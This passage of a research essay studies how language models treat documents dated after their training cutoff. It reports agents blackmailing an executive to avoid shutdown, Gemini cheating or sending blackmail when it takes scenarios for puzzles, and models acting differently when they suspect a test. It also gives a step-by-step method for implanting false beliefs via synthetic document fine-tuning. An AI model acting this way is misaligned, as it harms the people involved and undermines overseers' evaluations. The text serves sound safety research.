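The researchers then looked for the answers that most affected date confusion. As a baseline, they randomly mixed answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro with answers from the Olmo data. Date confusion rose smoothly with the share of Gemini answers. Based on that pattern, changing 7 percent of the answers should change the score by roughly 7 percent of the difference between the two unmixed sets.

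The Gemini or Olmo answer mentioned a date in 734 of the 10,000 cases. Swapping the answers in these cases had a far larger effect than the baseline predicts. The table shows the results for different combinations.

| Answers to the 734 date-mentioning prompts | Answers to the other 9,266 prompts | Date confusion |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro | present |
| Olmo data | Olmo data | absent |
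| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Olmo data | present |
| Olmo data | Gemini 3.1 Pro | absent |
| prompts deleted | Gemini 3.1 Pro | still present |
| prompts deleted | Olmo data | still absent |

The answers to a few hundred prompts were enough to produce the behaviour. Replacing those answers removed it, but deleting the same prompts had almost no effect.

The results probably differ because the swap replaces the answers it removes, which gives the model 734 examples that mention dates without Gemini's scepticism. The deletion leaves no such examples, so the model's handling of dates has to come from the other 9,266 answers. If these all come from Gemini, they seem to be enough to bring back the disbelief. The researchers aren't sure how. The remaining answers might contain mild traces of the behaviour that the rater missed, or they might convey a general character that includes it.

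The team also tried other groups of prompts, including those where one of the two answers refused the request (210 prompts), engaged in role-play (540) or mentioned that the situation might be a simulation (2,327). None of these changed date confusion by more than the researchers expected. This is some evidence against the idea that date disbelief comes from a wider habit of treating everything as a simulation, because the answers that mentioned a simulation should then have had the largest effect. A tendency to role-play doesn't seem to explain it either, since role-play had a large effect on blackmail but no special effect on date confusion.

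### Whether pretraining is enough

The probability argument rests on the premise that nearly everything in the pretraining text dated after the cutoff is fiction, forecast or error. In its simplest form, it implies that any model with a cutoff in January 2025 should doubt a document from 2026. One of the seven hypotheses on Google DeepMind's list was a strong version of this view, in which pretraining fixes the behaviour so firmly that it would appear whatever data the model was fine-tuned on.

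The experiment shows that pretraining alone doesn't determine whether a model says it doubts the date. All four fine-tuned models started from the same pretrained weights and saw the same prompts, but whether they expressed disbelief depended on who had written the answers.

Removing ordinary answers about dates from the Olmo fine-tuning data did not make the model voice doubt about later dates, which is further evidence against the view that pretrained models doubt them by default. If they did, fine-tuning on those answers might suppress the doubt, and removing them should bring it back. Other answers in the Olmo data may have suppressed the doubt without mentioning a date, but the simpler explanation is that this base model has no strong tendency to voice it.

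Pretraining may still contribute, because a model can't doubt that the year is 2026 unless something in its weights marks 2026 as late. In van Adrichem and colleagues' tests, the tense switch came from pretraining and the stated year from fine-tuning. Perhaps a model learns in pretraining which dates are late, and fine-tuning determines whether it objects to them. The study from Google DeepMind is consistent with this but can't confirm it, because the researchers didn't train Olmo 3's base model on Gemini's answers. If that training also made the base model sceptical, pretraining on Google's data would matter little; otherwise, the scepticism would depend on something in Gemini's pretraining as well as on the answers.

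The study also does not establish where the teacher's disbelief came from. Gemini 3.1 Pro may have learned it from an earlier teacher, but the first model in that chain must have acquired it another way, possibly from pretraining.

The score also counts only stated disbelief. QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 may have taught the model to summarise a document without commenting on its date. The model might still give a document from 2026 less weight in a practical decision, such as whether a start-up should set money aside for an audit. To find out, someone would have to give the fine-tuned models the same documents and test whether they use the contents in later answers. The experiment shows that developers can remove stated disbelief through fine-tuning, which is useful to them, but it doesn't show that the models have stopped discounting the documents as fiction.

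### Gemma, Qwen and the proposed causes

The disbelief doesn't appear to be unique to Google's models. A commenter on the study described a quick test of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B and two of Google's open Gemma models, Gemma3-27B and Gemma4-31B. The Gemma models showed date disbelief, the commenter wrote, "but not much more than Qwen". The comment gives no counts and doesn't describe the prompts, so it is weak evidence about the rates. But Qwen3.5-27B named the year in its system prompt every time in van Adrichem and colleagues' test of 351 years, so a model may be able to repeat any date it receives and still express doubt about it during another task.

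One proposed cause is heavy reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training software strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. Many of these tasks involve invented companies, emails and web pages, so a model trained heavily on them would have good reason to expect the next document to be invented too. Training a model to resist prompt injection, where somebody hides instructions in a web page or a file, could have a similar side effect, since it teaches the model to be suspicious of what a tool returns.

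The fine-tuned versions of Gemini 3 Flash became sceptical without any reinforcement learning of their own, so a model doesn't need that training to acquire the behaviour. Reinforcement learning could still be the original source, because a teacher that became sceptical during it can pass the scepticism on through its answers. Google DeepMind says that, in general, a behaviour is easier to transfer to later models once a teacher has it, for instance from reinforcement learning. Measuring date disbelief in one model before and after reinforcement learning would be a direct test.

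Another suggested explanation is overfitting, in which a model learns its training examples so closely that it handles slightly different cases badly. For instance, a model whose examples all assume that the year is 2024 might treat any other year as an error. But the students in the study learned from general prompts written for another model, and they expressed the disbelief when given a separate set of documents. They must have learned something more general than the right replies to particular prompts, though this could include the assumption that the year is 2024.

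According to the learned-persona explanation, a model fine-tuned on thousands of answers infers what sort of assistant would give them, then behaves like that assistant in new situations. This would explain why deletion fails, since a model could infer the character almost as well from 9,266 of Gemini's answers as from 10,000. The researchers also regard the smooth effect of random mixing as mild evidence for this explanation. But of the three behaviours they studied, blackmail and date confusion depended on the teacher while negative emotion hardly did, so the students can't simply have taken on a single set of Gemini traits.

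The researchers also considered subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a trait from a teacher model's answers even when those answers are unrelated to the trait. This is known to happen when the two models start from the same weights. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash don't, so subliminal learning probably isn't the explanation here.

### Late dates in unrelated tasks

A model's other work might suffer if it spends its reasoning on whether 2026 is real. In *The Date You Didn't Set*, Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) measured how much the date in a system prompt affects tasks unrelated to dates. They tested six open models, all released in 2024 or 2025, on general knowledge, mathematics, programming and following instructions, and changed only the date.

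Changing the date in the system prompt from one date to another between 2024 and 2026 switched a median of 6.6 percent of answers between right and wrong. Most of these switches cancelled out, and the overall score typically moved by about two percentage points. Moving the date by one day switched 4.3 percent of answers. Changing the batch size, which is how many prompts the computer handles at once, switched 4.2 percent, so much of the effect looks like models' ordinary sensitivity to tiny changes. No date in the three-year window caused a statistically significant loss of accuracy. All six models have training cutoffs before 2026, so a date somewhat past the cutoff doesn't seem to make them much worse at unrelated work.

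Zahran and colleagues also searched about 3.7 million dates, from the year 0 to 9999, for those that changed the output most. Some of these dates lowered the scores of two Llama models by 19 to 36.5 percentage points, mostly because the models refused to answer. The significant drops came from dates in 1342, 1941, 1963 and 3846. Only one of these years is in the future, so strange dates in general seem to cause the refusals. The other four models had no significant drops, even with the dates the search found for them.

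### Models released since mid-2026

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI don't appear to have published a rate of date disbelief for any model released since mid-2026. The nearest figures are from Zhang and Stadie, who asked models to judge whether news passages were real. Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 each called between 42 and 68 percent of the genuine passages fabricated. An older benchmark suggests that earlier models were also less accurate on later claims. In *RealFactBench* (2025), GPT-4o's fact-checking accuracy fell from 70 percent on claims from before 2024 to 49 percent on newer ones, though its errors include both real claims it rejected and false ones it accepted.

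Unprompted doubt seems to be rarer. In Zhang and Stadie's study, few of the explanations that came with forecasts questioned the invented event. Kaufman's examples came from reasoning that a user has to open separately, and explanations written for a reader may leave out such doubts, so the difference doesn't show that newer models have stopped producing them.

Anthropic still appears to guard against the problem in its instructions to its own models. In the published system prompt for Claude Opus 5, the company tells the model about a suspension in June 2026 connected with export controls. It explains that these events came after the training data and that Claude knows about them only from this notice, and it instructs Claude to confirm them if a user asks and not to deny that the suspension happened. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, describes the passage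 as a way of keeping Claude from giving incorrect answers on the subject.

Anthropic added an instruction not to deny the suspension, so it evidently thought that a plain statement of the facts might not be enough. The passage doesn't prove that Opus 5 denied the suspension in tests. A model might also deny an event because it has never come across it, without treating it as invented. Such a notice works for one important event at a time, and no company can write one for every news story that a user might paste into a prompt.

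More recent training data also reduces the problem. Claude Fable 5 has a training cutoff of January 2026, according to Anthropic, so a news story from the autumn of 2026 came less than a year after it. The same story came more than a year and a half after Gemini 3 Flash's cutoff of January 2025. But people keep using a model as it ages, and the audit law would be just as far in the future for a newer model if its author moved the date forward by as much as the cutoff had moved.

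## Whether a fabricated future in the prompt changes behaviour

In Kaufman's transcripts, Gemini's reasoning described search results as fictional, but its answers mostly relied on them. A test of whether an invented future changes behaviour therefore has to measure belief and action separately.

### Four responses to an invented law

Suppose an AI agent manages the Canadian start-up's compliance calendar and can book appointments. Someone adds the invented news item about the AI Audit Act to its prompt. The agent could respond in four ways.

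| Response | What the agent does | Audits booked, compared with no news item |
|---|---|---|
| Believes and acts | takes the law as real and books an auditor for early 2027 | more |
| Disbelieves but plays along | takes the item for part of an exercise and books the auditor that the exercise seems to call for | more |
| Disbelieves and ignores it | takes the item for fiction and manages the calendar as usual | the same |
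| Disbelieves and grows more careful | suspects a trap and books nothing without the owner's approval | fewer |

An increase in bookings doesn't show that the agent believed the item about the law, because an agent that was only playing along would make the same bookings. If bookings don't increase, the agent may still have believed the item but decided that April 2027 was too far away to plan for.

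An instruction can also change a model's output without making the document any more credible. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) tested models with real but outdated recommendations, such as medical advice that experts have since withdrawn. It counted only questions that the model answered correctly without the document. With a neutral heading, the outdated medical advice turned 30 percent of a Llama model's correct answers into wrong ones, and 37 percent of a Qwen model's. Adding an instruction to follow the document if it conflicted with prior knowledge raised the figures to 66 and 75 percent. The recommendation and its date stayed the same, so most of the extra errors probably came from the models obeying the instruction.

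In the same study, Ahmed and colleagues asked a Llama model about the status of each recommendation. It labelled all 87 outdated recommendations as superseded, but it also gave that label to 39 of the 87 current ones. Models sometimes followed recommendations that they had labelled superseded or uncertain. Although the labels weren't very accurate, a model that labels a document outdated and then answers from it is close to the case in the second row of the table.

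### How disbelief dilutes an effect

A document can have a strong effect on the runs that believe it and still barely change the average. Suppose the agent books an audit in 10 percent of runs without the news item, simply because some companies want one. In runs that believe the item, the rate is 40 percent. In runs that don't, the item has no effect. If 20 percent of runs believe it, the experimenter observes

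> 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 10% = 16%

The item raises the rate by 30 percentage points among believers, but by only 6 points overall. When disbelief has no effect of its own, the general rule is

> observed change = share of runs that believe × effect on those runs

A diluted effect is much harder to detect. By the usual standards (a 5 percent significance level and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect), an experimenter needs about 30 runs with the document and 30 without it to detect a rise from 10 to 40 percent. Detecting a rise from 10 to 16 percent takes about 490 runs of each kind. An experimenter with a small sample could easily miss the smaller rise and might conclude that fabricated future context doesn't change behaviour.

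The observed 16 percent also has several possible explanations. The model might believe the item in every run but respond weakly, with a rise of 6 points. Or it might never believe the item but act as if it were true in a fifth of runs, and book at the 40 percent rate in those. It might also believe the item in only a few runs but respond strongly in those, in which case a more convincing document could raise the rate a lot. A more convincing document would change nothing if the model already believed the item in every run.

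A separate measurement of belief would help. If the experimenter knows that 20 percent of runs believe the item, dividing 6 points by 0.2 recovers the 30-point effect. But this works only if the item leaves the other runs unchanged. Suppose that disbelief makes the agent more careful, so that the rate in the other 80 percent of runs falls from 10 to 2.5 percent. The observed rate is then

> 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 2.5% = 10%

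This is the same as the rate without the item, although the item changed behaviour in both groups. How a model behaves when it disbelieves the text therefore matters as much as how often it disbelieves it. The best evidence on how models behave when they disbelieve comes from tests of misbehaviour in invented companies.

### Invented emails and blackmail

Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* (2025) tested 16 models in the role of an AI agent that can read and send emails at an invented company. In one scenario, invented emails reveal that an executive named Kyle is having an affair and plans to shut the agent down at 5 p.m. that day. The researchers wrote the scenario so that blackmail looked like the agent's only way to prevent the shutdown.

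Text in the prompt strongly affected what the agents did. In a control version with no threat to the agent and no conflict over its goals, no model blackmailed anyone. When the threat of replacement was added, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 86 of 100 runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 78, and GPT-4.1 in almost none. When the agent also had an assigned goal that the company was abandoning, the rates were 96 percent for Opus 4 and 80 percent for GPT-4.1.

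Fabricated context can therefore change actions as well as answers. But a model could blackmail Kyle because it believes the threat is real, or because it treats the emails as fiction and continues the story. To investigate this, Anthropic added an instruction to the blackmail scenario's system prompt, asking Opus 4 to consider whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment before doing anything else. The researchers ran this version 500 times and sorted the runs by what the model concluded.

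| Conclusion in the model's reasoning | Share of runs | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|---|
| Real deployment | 21.4% | 55.1% |
| Evaluation | 64.8% | 6.5% |
| No conclusion | 13.8% | not given |

Opus 4 blackmailed about eight times as often when it concluded that the situation was real as when it concluded that it was an evaluation. This is consistent with the model being more careful when it suspects a test. However, the model reached those conclusions itself instead of being assigned them, so whatever led it to a conclusion may also have affected how it acted. For example, if the model happened to start a run by considering ethics, it might be more likely both to mention a test and to refuse. Anthropic adds that a model's stated reasoning may not reflect the process that produced its action, so the statements may not show what the model believed.

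The notice also seems to have changed behaviour by itself. The shares in the table correspond to 107, 324 and 69 runs. The overall blackmail rate was between 16 percent, if none of the 69 runs without a conclusion ended in blackmail, and about 30 percent, if all of them did. Without the notice, Opus 4's rate was 86 percent under the threat of replacement alone and 96 percent with the conflict over goals. Anthropic suggests that models may assume a situation is real unless a prompt raises the question. This could explain part of the drop but not all of it, since the rate was only 55.1 percent even when the model concluded that the situation was real. Raising the question apparently made the model more careful whatever it concluded. Asking a model whether a document is authentic before it acts may also change what it does.

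In a 2026 follow-up, Anthropic chose its main case studies from runs in which the model never mentioned being tested, but warned that this was far from enough to rule out subtler forms of evaluation awareness.

### Models that take a test for a puzzle

Suspicion can also make behaviour worse. The team at Google DeepMind that studied date confusion has also examined what Gemini does when its reasoning treats a scenario as contrived. It used three sets of tests:

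- 400 runs in 40 simulated workplaces where a task conflicts with ethics. In one, the agent has to make sure that a clinic's patient records are complete before an audit, and finds that data is missing.
- 60 runs of a guessing game. The model has 15 attempts to find a number between 1 and 1,024, the hints are wrong 30 percent of the time, and the answer is in a file that the model can open. The instructions tell it not to cheat.
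- 100 runs of a version of the blackmail scenario, from which the team had removed some sentences that encouraged scheming.

A second model read Gemini's full reasoning and scored it from 0 to 5 for signs that Gemini thought the scenario was not what it was presented as. Scores of 2 or more counted as clear awareness. The second model also scored how ethically Gemini had acted. In the runs with clear awareness, Gemini acted unethically almost as often as it did across all runs.

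The average combines two opposite effects. Gemini took fewer unethical actions than usual when its reasoning described the scenario as a trap or a test of its ethics, and more when its reasoning described a puzzle, a test of ability or a simulation without consequences. It often compared the tests to "capture the flag" contests, in which hackers win by breaking into a system set up for that purpose. In one run of the blackmail scenario, it reasoned that the executive's affair, the deadline and the unreachable chief executive were "a classic puzzle setup", with blackmail as the solution.

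Models that disbelieved the prompt thus played along in some runs and were more cautious in others, sometimes in the same scenario. Both responses could occur in one run. Gemini drafted a blackmail email, called the prompt "a clear AI safety sandbox", and sent the email anyway.

Most of the runs with clear awareness fell into the ethics-test and puzzle groups, so there is less evidence about traps and simulations. The second model was also from the Gemini family, though the team got similar results when GPT-5.4 judged a sample. Gemini's behaviour isn't universal, since Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 reliably avoided unethical actions in all three sets of tests. However, the team saw similar behaviour in at least one other model, Kimi K2.5.

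The team also states that it has no direct causal evidence. Gemini might cheat because it takes the task for a puzzle, or it might be inclined to cheat anyway and mention puzzles along the way. A causal test has to change the suspicion itself. Google DeepMind cites such a test on a Claude Opus model. Researchers altered the model's internal activations to make it mention evaluations less often, and its rate of misbehaviour rose. This supports the idea that suspicion had been reducing that model's misbehaviour, but altering activations can have side effects, which may account for some of the rise.

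None of these studies varied a date. They concern the suspicion that a scenario is a test, so they apply to a future-dated document only if a late date produces a similar suspicion. Gemini's reasoning about the vice president in 2026 suggests that it sometimes does. Even then, the studies give little guidance about which way behaviour would change. A model may book no auditor if it thinks the audit law is a trap, or book one promptly if it thinks the law is part of a planning exercise.

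### Real documents from after the cutoff

Models use real documents from after their training cutoff to answer questions, at least when the document is placed directly in the prompt. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) collected 225 facts that changed after 16 February 2026, the latest reported training cutoff among the models they tested. For example, Enrique Lores replaced Alex Chriss as chief executive of PayPal on 1 March. Every prompt stated the current date.

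In one experiment, models judged whether about 50 outdated claims about sport were accurate, such as a claim that a footballer still played for a former club. When the models had to find the right Wikipedia page in a list of search results, Gemma 4 31B endorsed 14 of 50 outdated claims and gpt-oss-20b endorsed 11 of 47. When the prompt contained that page, Gemma endorsed none and gpt-oss-20b endorsed one of 50. Qwen3 8B, a smaller model, improved only from 16 to 8 errors out of 49.

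If these models had dismissed every later page as fiction, they should have kept giving the old club. Most of the errors in the search condition seem to come from not opening a page rather than from disbelieving one, since Gemma opened no page in any of its 14 failures. A footballer's transfer is also an ordinary event that a model has little reason to doubt, while a document written to influence a model will often report something more surprising.

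Walters and colleagues also looked inside three models while the prompt contained both a claim about the old club and a page naming the new one. They estimated which answer the model favoured at each layer. When Qwen3 8B wrongly gave the old club, the new club had ranked above it in some of the upper layers, and the old club overtook it in the last few. The page had affected the model's computation but not its answer, so an unchanged answer is also poor evidence that a model gave a document no weight.

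### Experiments that change only a date

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that changes only the date of a steering document, from before a model's cutoff to after it, and records what the model does. Hubinger and colleagues changed only the date of newspaper articles, but they asked text-davinci-002 whether the articles were authentic and didn't test its behaviour. Several newer studies change a date for other reasons.

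Ahmed and colleagues kept the document the same and changed the date on which the model had to answer. They chose 50 cases in which an official source states when an old rule or recommendation stopped applying. The model received the old document twice, once with a current date before that point and once with a current date after it, and chose between the old answer and the new one. Their measure was

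> gap = share of old answers while the document is valid − share of old answers after it has lapsed

The gap is 100 percentage points for a model that always takes the date into account and 0 for one that ignores it. Two other versions of the prompt also stated when the document stopped applying, one in a sentence and the other in a small table.

| Model | Dates only | End of validity in a sentence | End of validity in a table |
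|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 6 | 18 | 42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 30 | 28 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 12 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14 | 94 | 100 |

When the prompt gave only a date, even the larger models rarely changed their answers, but they changed them almost every time once it spelled out what the date implied. Missing information partly explains this, because a model that never learned when a rule lapsed can't infer from the current date that it has. But the result suggests that a bare date at the top of a document may have little influence on how a model uses the text below it. If this also holds for dates after the cutoff, the fiction discount could be small in practice because dates affect models' answers so little. This is an inference, because the study's dates weren't chosen with the models' cutoffs in mind.

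In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) asked four open models which of two equally relevant passages better matched a search query. They then put "Published on 1980/01/01" before the passage the model had preferred and "Published on 2025/01/01" before the other, and asked again. The preference reversed in up to 25 percent of cases on average. All four models came out before 2025, so the newer date must lie after their training cutoffs, yet they sometimes switched to the passage that carried it.

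This is slight evidence against the idea that models heavily discount future-dated text as fiction. However, the models judged relevance, and a passage from a novel can be relevant to a query. Some of the reversals might have occurred with any added text. Putting the same date on both passages would show whether they did. Comparing 2022 with 2025 would be more useful here than comparing 1980 with 2025.

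Changing the current date in the system prompt has effects that look like noise. *Dating the Model* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models with every date in 2024, on tasks that don't depend on the date. On mathematics problems, models averaged 7.75 percentage points higher accuracy on their best date than on their worst. No date was consistently better across models. A date that raised one model's multiple-choice score above its yearly average did the same for another model 51 percent of the time, about as often as expected by chance.

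Written output varies even more. Zahran and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt under two dates between 2024 and 2026, and the wording of the final answer differed in 38 to 81 percent of cases, depending on the model. An experimenter who compares a model's responses to the same document dated 2022 and 2025 will almost certainly see a difference, which may have nothing to do with the training cutoff.

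The refusals that strange dates caused in two Llama models seem to depend partly on the knowledge cutoff stated in the prompt. The models' standard prompt format gives a cutoff of December 2023 just above the current date, and one refusal included a remark that the year was 3846. In the smaller model, moving the stated cutoff to before the harmful years, 1941 and 1963, removed most of the damage. But moving it to the year 3000, after both of them, also removed 40 to 61 percent of the damage, so the order of the cutoff and the current date explains only part of the effect.

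### The experiment that is missing

To test whether a fabricated future changes behaviour, an experiment needs to show the model the same document with a date before or after the training cutoff, and with or without a label that calls it fiction. It also needs to measure belief and behaviour separately.

The AI Audit Act would be a poor choice of document. GPT-4o was trained on a great deal of text about Canada from before its October 2023 cutoff, so it could reject a version dated October 2021 because no such law appears in that text, but it would have nothing to check a version dated October 2025 against. Any difference between the two versions could then come from the model's knowledge of Canada rather than from the date. The document should describe something so obscure that the model is unlikely to know about it in either year, such as a notice that a small town now requires bakeries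 to have their ovens inspected within eighteen months. The agent would manage a bakery's calendar, and the experiment would measure whether it books an inspection.

Both dates should be far from the model's stated and measured cutoffs. According to Pęzik and colleagues, Cohere's Command R+ has a stated cutoff of July 2024, but its measured knowledge dropped in May 2022 and February 2023. A document dated October 2023 would therefore fall after the measured drops but before the stated cutoff. For GPT-4o, whose stated and measured cutoffs agree, October 2021 and October 2025 are each two years from the cutoff.

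The current date in the prompt should change with the document's date, perhaps to two weeks after it. If the current date were always November 2025, the deadline in the older notice would have passed in April 2023, and a sensible agent would treat the notice differently for that reason alone. But changing the current date introduces the noise that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured. The experimenter therefore needs several dates on each side of the cutoff, with comparison runs that omit the notice on each date.

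Half of the runs with the notice include a sentence above it attributing it to a short story. Earlier work suggests that such labels can matter. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that a false claim swayed models far more often when the prompt attributed it to a credible outside source than when it was the user's own belief. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) compares sources such as newspapers, government and social media by attributing equally plausible conflicting facts to them, so that only the source differs. The same method would suit tests of a fiction label, with some care about the order and wording of the options.

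The table shows made-up booking rates for a model that strongly discounts documents dated after its training cutoff. As before, the booking rate is 10 percent when the model doesn't believe the notice and 40 percent when it does. The table assumes that the model believes the unlabelled notice in 80 percent of runs if the notice is dated before the cutoff and in 20 percent if it is dated after. With the fiction label, the model believes the notice in 10 percent of runs, whatever the date, because it overlooks the label in those runs.

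| | Dated before the cutoff | Dated after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| No label | 34% | 16% |
| Fiction label | 13% | 13% |

The fiction label lowers the booking rate by 21 points when the notice is dated before the cutoff, but by only 3 points when it is dated after. The smaller drop fits a model that already treats the later notice as fiction, because the label then adds little information. If the label lowered the rate by about the same amount in both cases, the late date would not be acting as a fiction label. The labelled runs also help estimate how often the agent acts on text it has been told is fictional. A booking rate of 30 percent under the label would suggest that it does so often, and bookings would then be weak evidence of belief.

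To measure belief, the experimenter could copy each conversation just before the agent acts. In one copy, the agent carries on with its work. In the other, it answers a question that doesn't mention the notice but whose answer depends on it, such as what a new bakery in the town should budget for in its first two years. The question then can't affect the action the way Anthropic's notice apparently did. But no single run supplies both an action and an answer, so the experimenter can compare only rates across groups of runs. Asking the question after the action would link the two, but the agent might then answer in a way that justifies what it just did.

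Testing a second model whose cutoff is later than October 2025 would show whether GPT-4o discounts the notice because October 2025 is after its own cutoff. If that is the cause, the second model should not discount the notice. If both models do, the cause may be the date itself or the way the notice is written.

At the rates in the table, about 140 runs in each of the four cells would be enough to detect a difference in the label's effect before and after the cutoff. This assumes the runs are independent, but 140 runs with the same oven notice would mostly show how the model responds to that notice. It would be better to use dozens of different notices, with a few runs of each.

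An oven inspection is also mild behaviour, and safety researchers are more interested in actions such as blackmail. Google DeepMind's team reports that it is very hard to get models to do anything concerning without some drama in the scenario. Drama makes models suspect a test whatever the date. If a model already takes a scenario for a test in 65 percent of runs, as Opus 4 did after Anthropic's notice, a late date can change the conclusion in at most the other 35 percent. The effect of the date should therefore be easiest to find in dull documents, and may be hard to detect in the dramatic scenarios that safety researchers most want to test.

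## Future-dated documents in training compared with the prompt

In the experiments so far, the future-dated document was in the model's prompt. A developer can also train the model on the document, so that its claim is in the weights and not in the prompt. Models believe a claim more firmly after such training than when it appears only in the prompt, often even when every training document opens with a notice that the claim is false.

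### What training rewards

When a model trains on a document, the software scores it only on how well it predicts each token:

> loss = −Σ log P(token | earlier tokens in the document)

Suppose a document about the AI Audit Act contains the phrase "applies from April 2027", and the model gives "2027" a probability of 2 percent after "April". With natural logarithms, this token adds 3.9 to the loss. Once training raises the probability to 90 percent, it adds only 0.1. The reduction is the same for a news report, a novel or a forgery, because the formula doesn't depend on whether the text is true.

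When a model reads a future-dated document in its prompt, it can write out its reasoning before answering the user. It can consider who might have made the document, compare the contents with what it knows, and decide to disregard them. The model writes no such reasoning during ordinary training on documents.

Training on future-dated documents also undermines the probability argument for disbelief. If a developer trains GPT-4o on thousands of sober reports dated October 2025, fiction, forecasts and errors no longer make up nearly all the late-dated text in its training data. This follows from the argument, but how much difference it makes to a real model is an open question.

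However, a model can get better at predicting the documents either by learning that Canada has an audit law or by learning that a certain kind of document mentions one, and the loss doesn't determine which it learns. With famous fiction, models clearly do the latter. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, asked Qwen3-8B whether various things were real or fictional. It gave "real" an average probability of 0.2 percent for Hogwarts, Darth Vader and 22 other well-known fictional things, although its training text must mention them very often. But the web also has reviews, interviews and encyclopaedia pages that call Hogwarts fictional, while a collection of documents written to implant a claim normally has none that call the claim fictional.

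### Synthetic document fine-tuning

Synthetic document fine-tuning is further training on invented documents so that the model comes to hold the claims they make. Researchers at Anthropic described the method in April 2025. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, refined it and tested how deeply models hold the claims. For something like the audit law, their procedure would go as follows:

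1. Write several paragraphs about a world in which the claim is true, including background and consequences. These might name the regulator, explain how auditors get a licence and give the size of the fines.
2. Have a language model list types of document that would exist in that world, such as news articles and textbooks, then think of particular documents of each type and write them in full.
3. Have the model criticise and revise each document.
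4. Put a short tag in front of each document, leave the tag out of the loss, and mix in an equal number of ordinary web pages. Without these precautions, the finished model tends to bring up the claim in unrelated conversations.
5. Fine-tune a chat model to predict the text of this mixture, much as in pretraining.

For each claim, Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 synthetic documents of about 500 tokens, which cost about $80 to write. Belief usually appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, though belief in the least plausible claims kept growing with more.

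They also varied the documents to see which features mattered. It helped a lot when the documents agreed with the original description and stated the claim directly, while realism mattered much less. It made no difference whether the documents cited real institutions, invented ones or none, although a named source can matter in a prompt. Models trained only on paraphrases of the description answered direct questions about as well as models trained on more varied documents, but they used the claim less when reasoning about related subjects.

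### How deeply models hold an implanted claim

Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false claims, mostly one at a time in Llama 3.3 70B. The claims fell into four groups by how strongly they conflicted with the model's existing knowledge.

| Kind of claim | Example | Conflict with the model's knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| After the cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | none |
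| Before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | reports of a recent event |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | technical knowledge |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | basic science |

For comparison, they had Claude 4.5 Sonnet write 20 system prompts for each claim, as convincing as it could make them, and used the best one. They also tried editing the weights directly, which did poorly on most tests.

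One set of tests checked whether a model used the claim in tasks that didn't mention it. For the false claim that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, the model had to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how fast hot ovens wear out. Prompted and trained models both used most of the claims. These results alone would suggest that a good prompt is about as effective as training.

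Prompted models often abandoned the claim when challenged, while trained models mostly kept it. Slocum and colleagues told the models to answer from common sense instead of from what they had been taught, asked them to find the errors in a text that repeated the claim, and had a second model argue against it for four turns. Trained models sometimes tried to persuade the second model that the claim was true. Extra reasoning made little difference. In a separate test, Qwen3-32B changed its position while reasoning at most 10 percent of the time.

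Models that were simply told to pretend a claim was true behaved much like those given the convincing prompts. They scored well on direct questions, but their scores collapsed under scrutiny. This is consistent with the idea that a prompted model is often playing along, like the agent that books an audit because the exercise seems to call for one. It isn't proof, because a person who had read a single article might also give way after four rounds of argument.

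Sutradhar and Roger found more evidence in the activations. They used a Jacobian lens, which translates a middle layer's activations into the words they make more likely, and counted words such as "false" and "mistaken" among the top ten. Just after reading a false claim in its system prompt, Qwen3-8B averaged 0.534 such words, compared with 0.007 after a true one. Copies of the model trained on a false claim averaged 0.006 when they read that claim, but 0.324 when they read false claims that other copies had learned. The untrained model's activations therefore seem to mark a false claim in its prompt as false, and training on the claim seems to remove that signal.

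The plausibility of a false claim strongly affected how well training instilled belief in it. The probability Llama gave the false answers before training explained nearly 60 percent of the variation in most of the later belief scores. Belief in egregiously false claims was the most fragile. For example, a model trained on a false inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but correctly identified it as an error when asked to criticise a text.

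Even when a model holds a claim firmly, it may not store it exactly like ordinary knowledge. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in Llama 3.1 8B and trained probes to separate the false ones from true statements, testing each probe on a subject it hadn't seen. The probes caught most of the false claims. The researchers found that one probe relied on features associated with hypothetical scenarios, so the model may represent some implanted claims a little like hypotheticals. However, the synthetic documents contained far more words expressing surprise than web pages do, and the probe could have picked up on a side effect of that. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found more generally that fine-tuning on a narrow subject biases a model's activations strongly enough for simple tools to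 reveal the subject.

### Training on documents marked as false

If models reasoned about where a training document came from, labelling it as false should stop them from believing it. Slocum and colleagues tested this by putting a notice at the top of every document saying that the document was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. A longer version also listed the untrue parts. In another test, the notice called the text a fake document from "Makebelievistan".

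The notices reduced belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on the more plausible ones. When the researchers showed models the same documents in a prompt and asked whether they were trustworthy, the models easily spotted the notice and recognised the documents as false. Llama 3.3 70B also learned the claims in the unmarked documents, even though it had rated many of those documents as highly synthetic before training on them.

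Slocum and colleagues give two possible explanations. A model may not use its ability to judge documents during training, or it may recognise that a document is false and learn the claim anyway. Either is plausible given how the loss works. A notice is a single sentence, identical in every document, so the model soon predicts it almost perfectly. The hundreds of tokens after it are still written as if the claim were true, and training keeps rewarding the model for predicting them. The model could learn that the claim holds only in text that follows such a notice, but apparently it mostly learns the claim without that condition.

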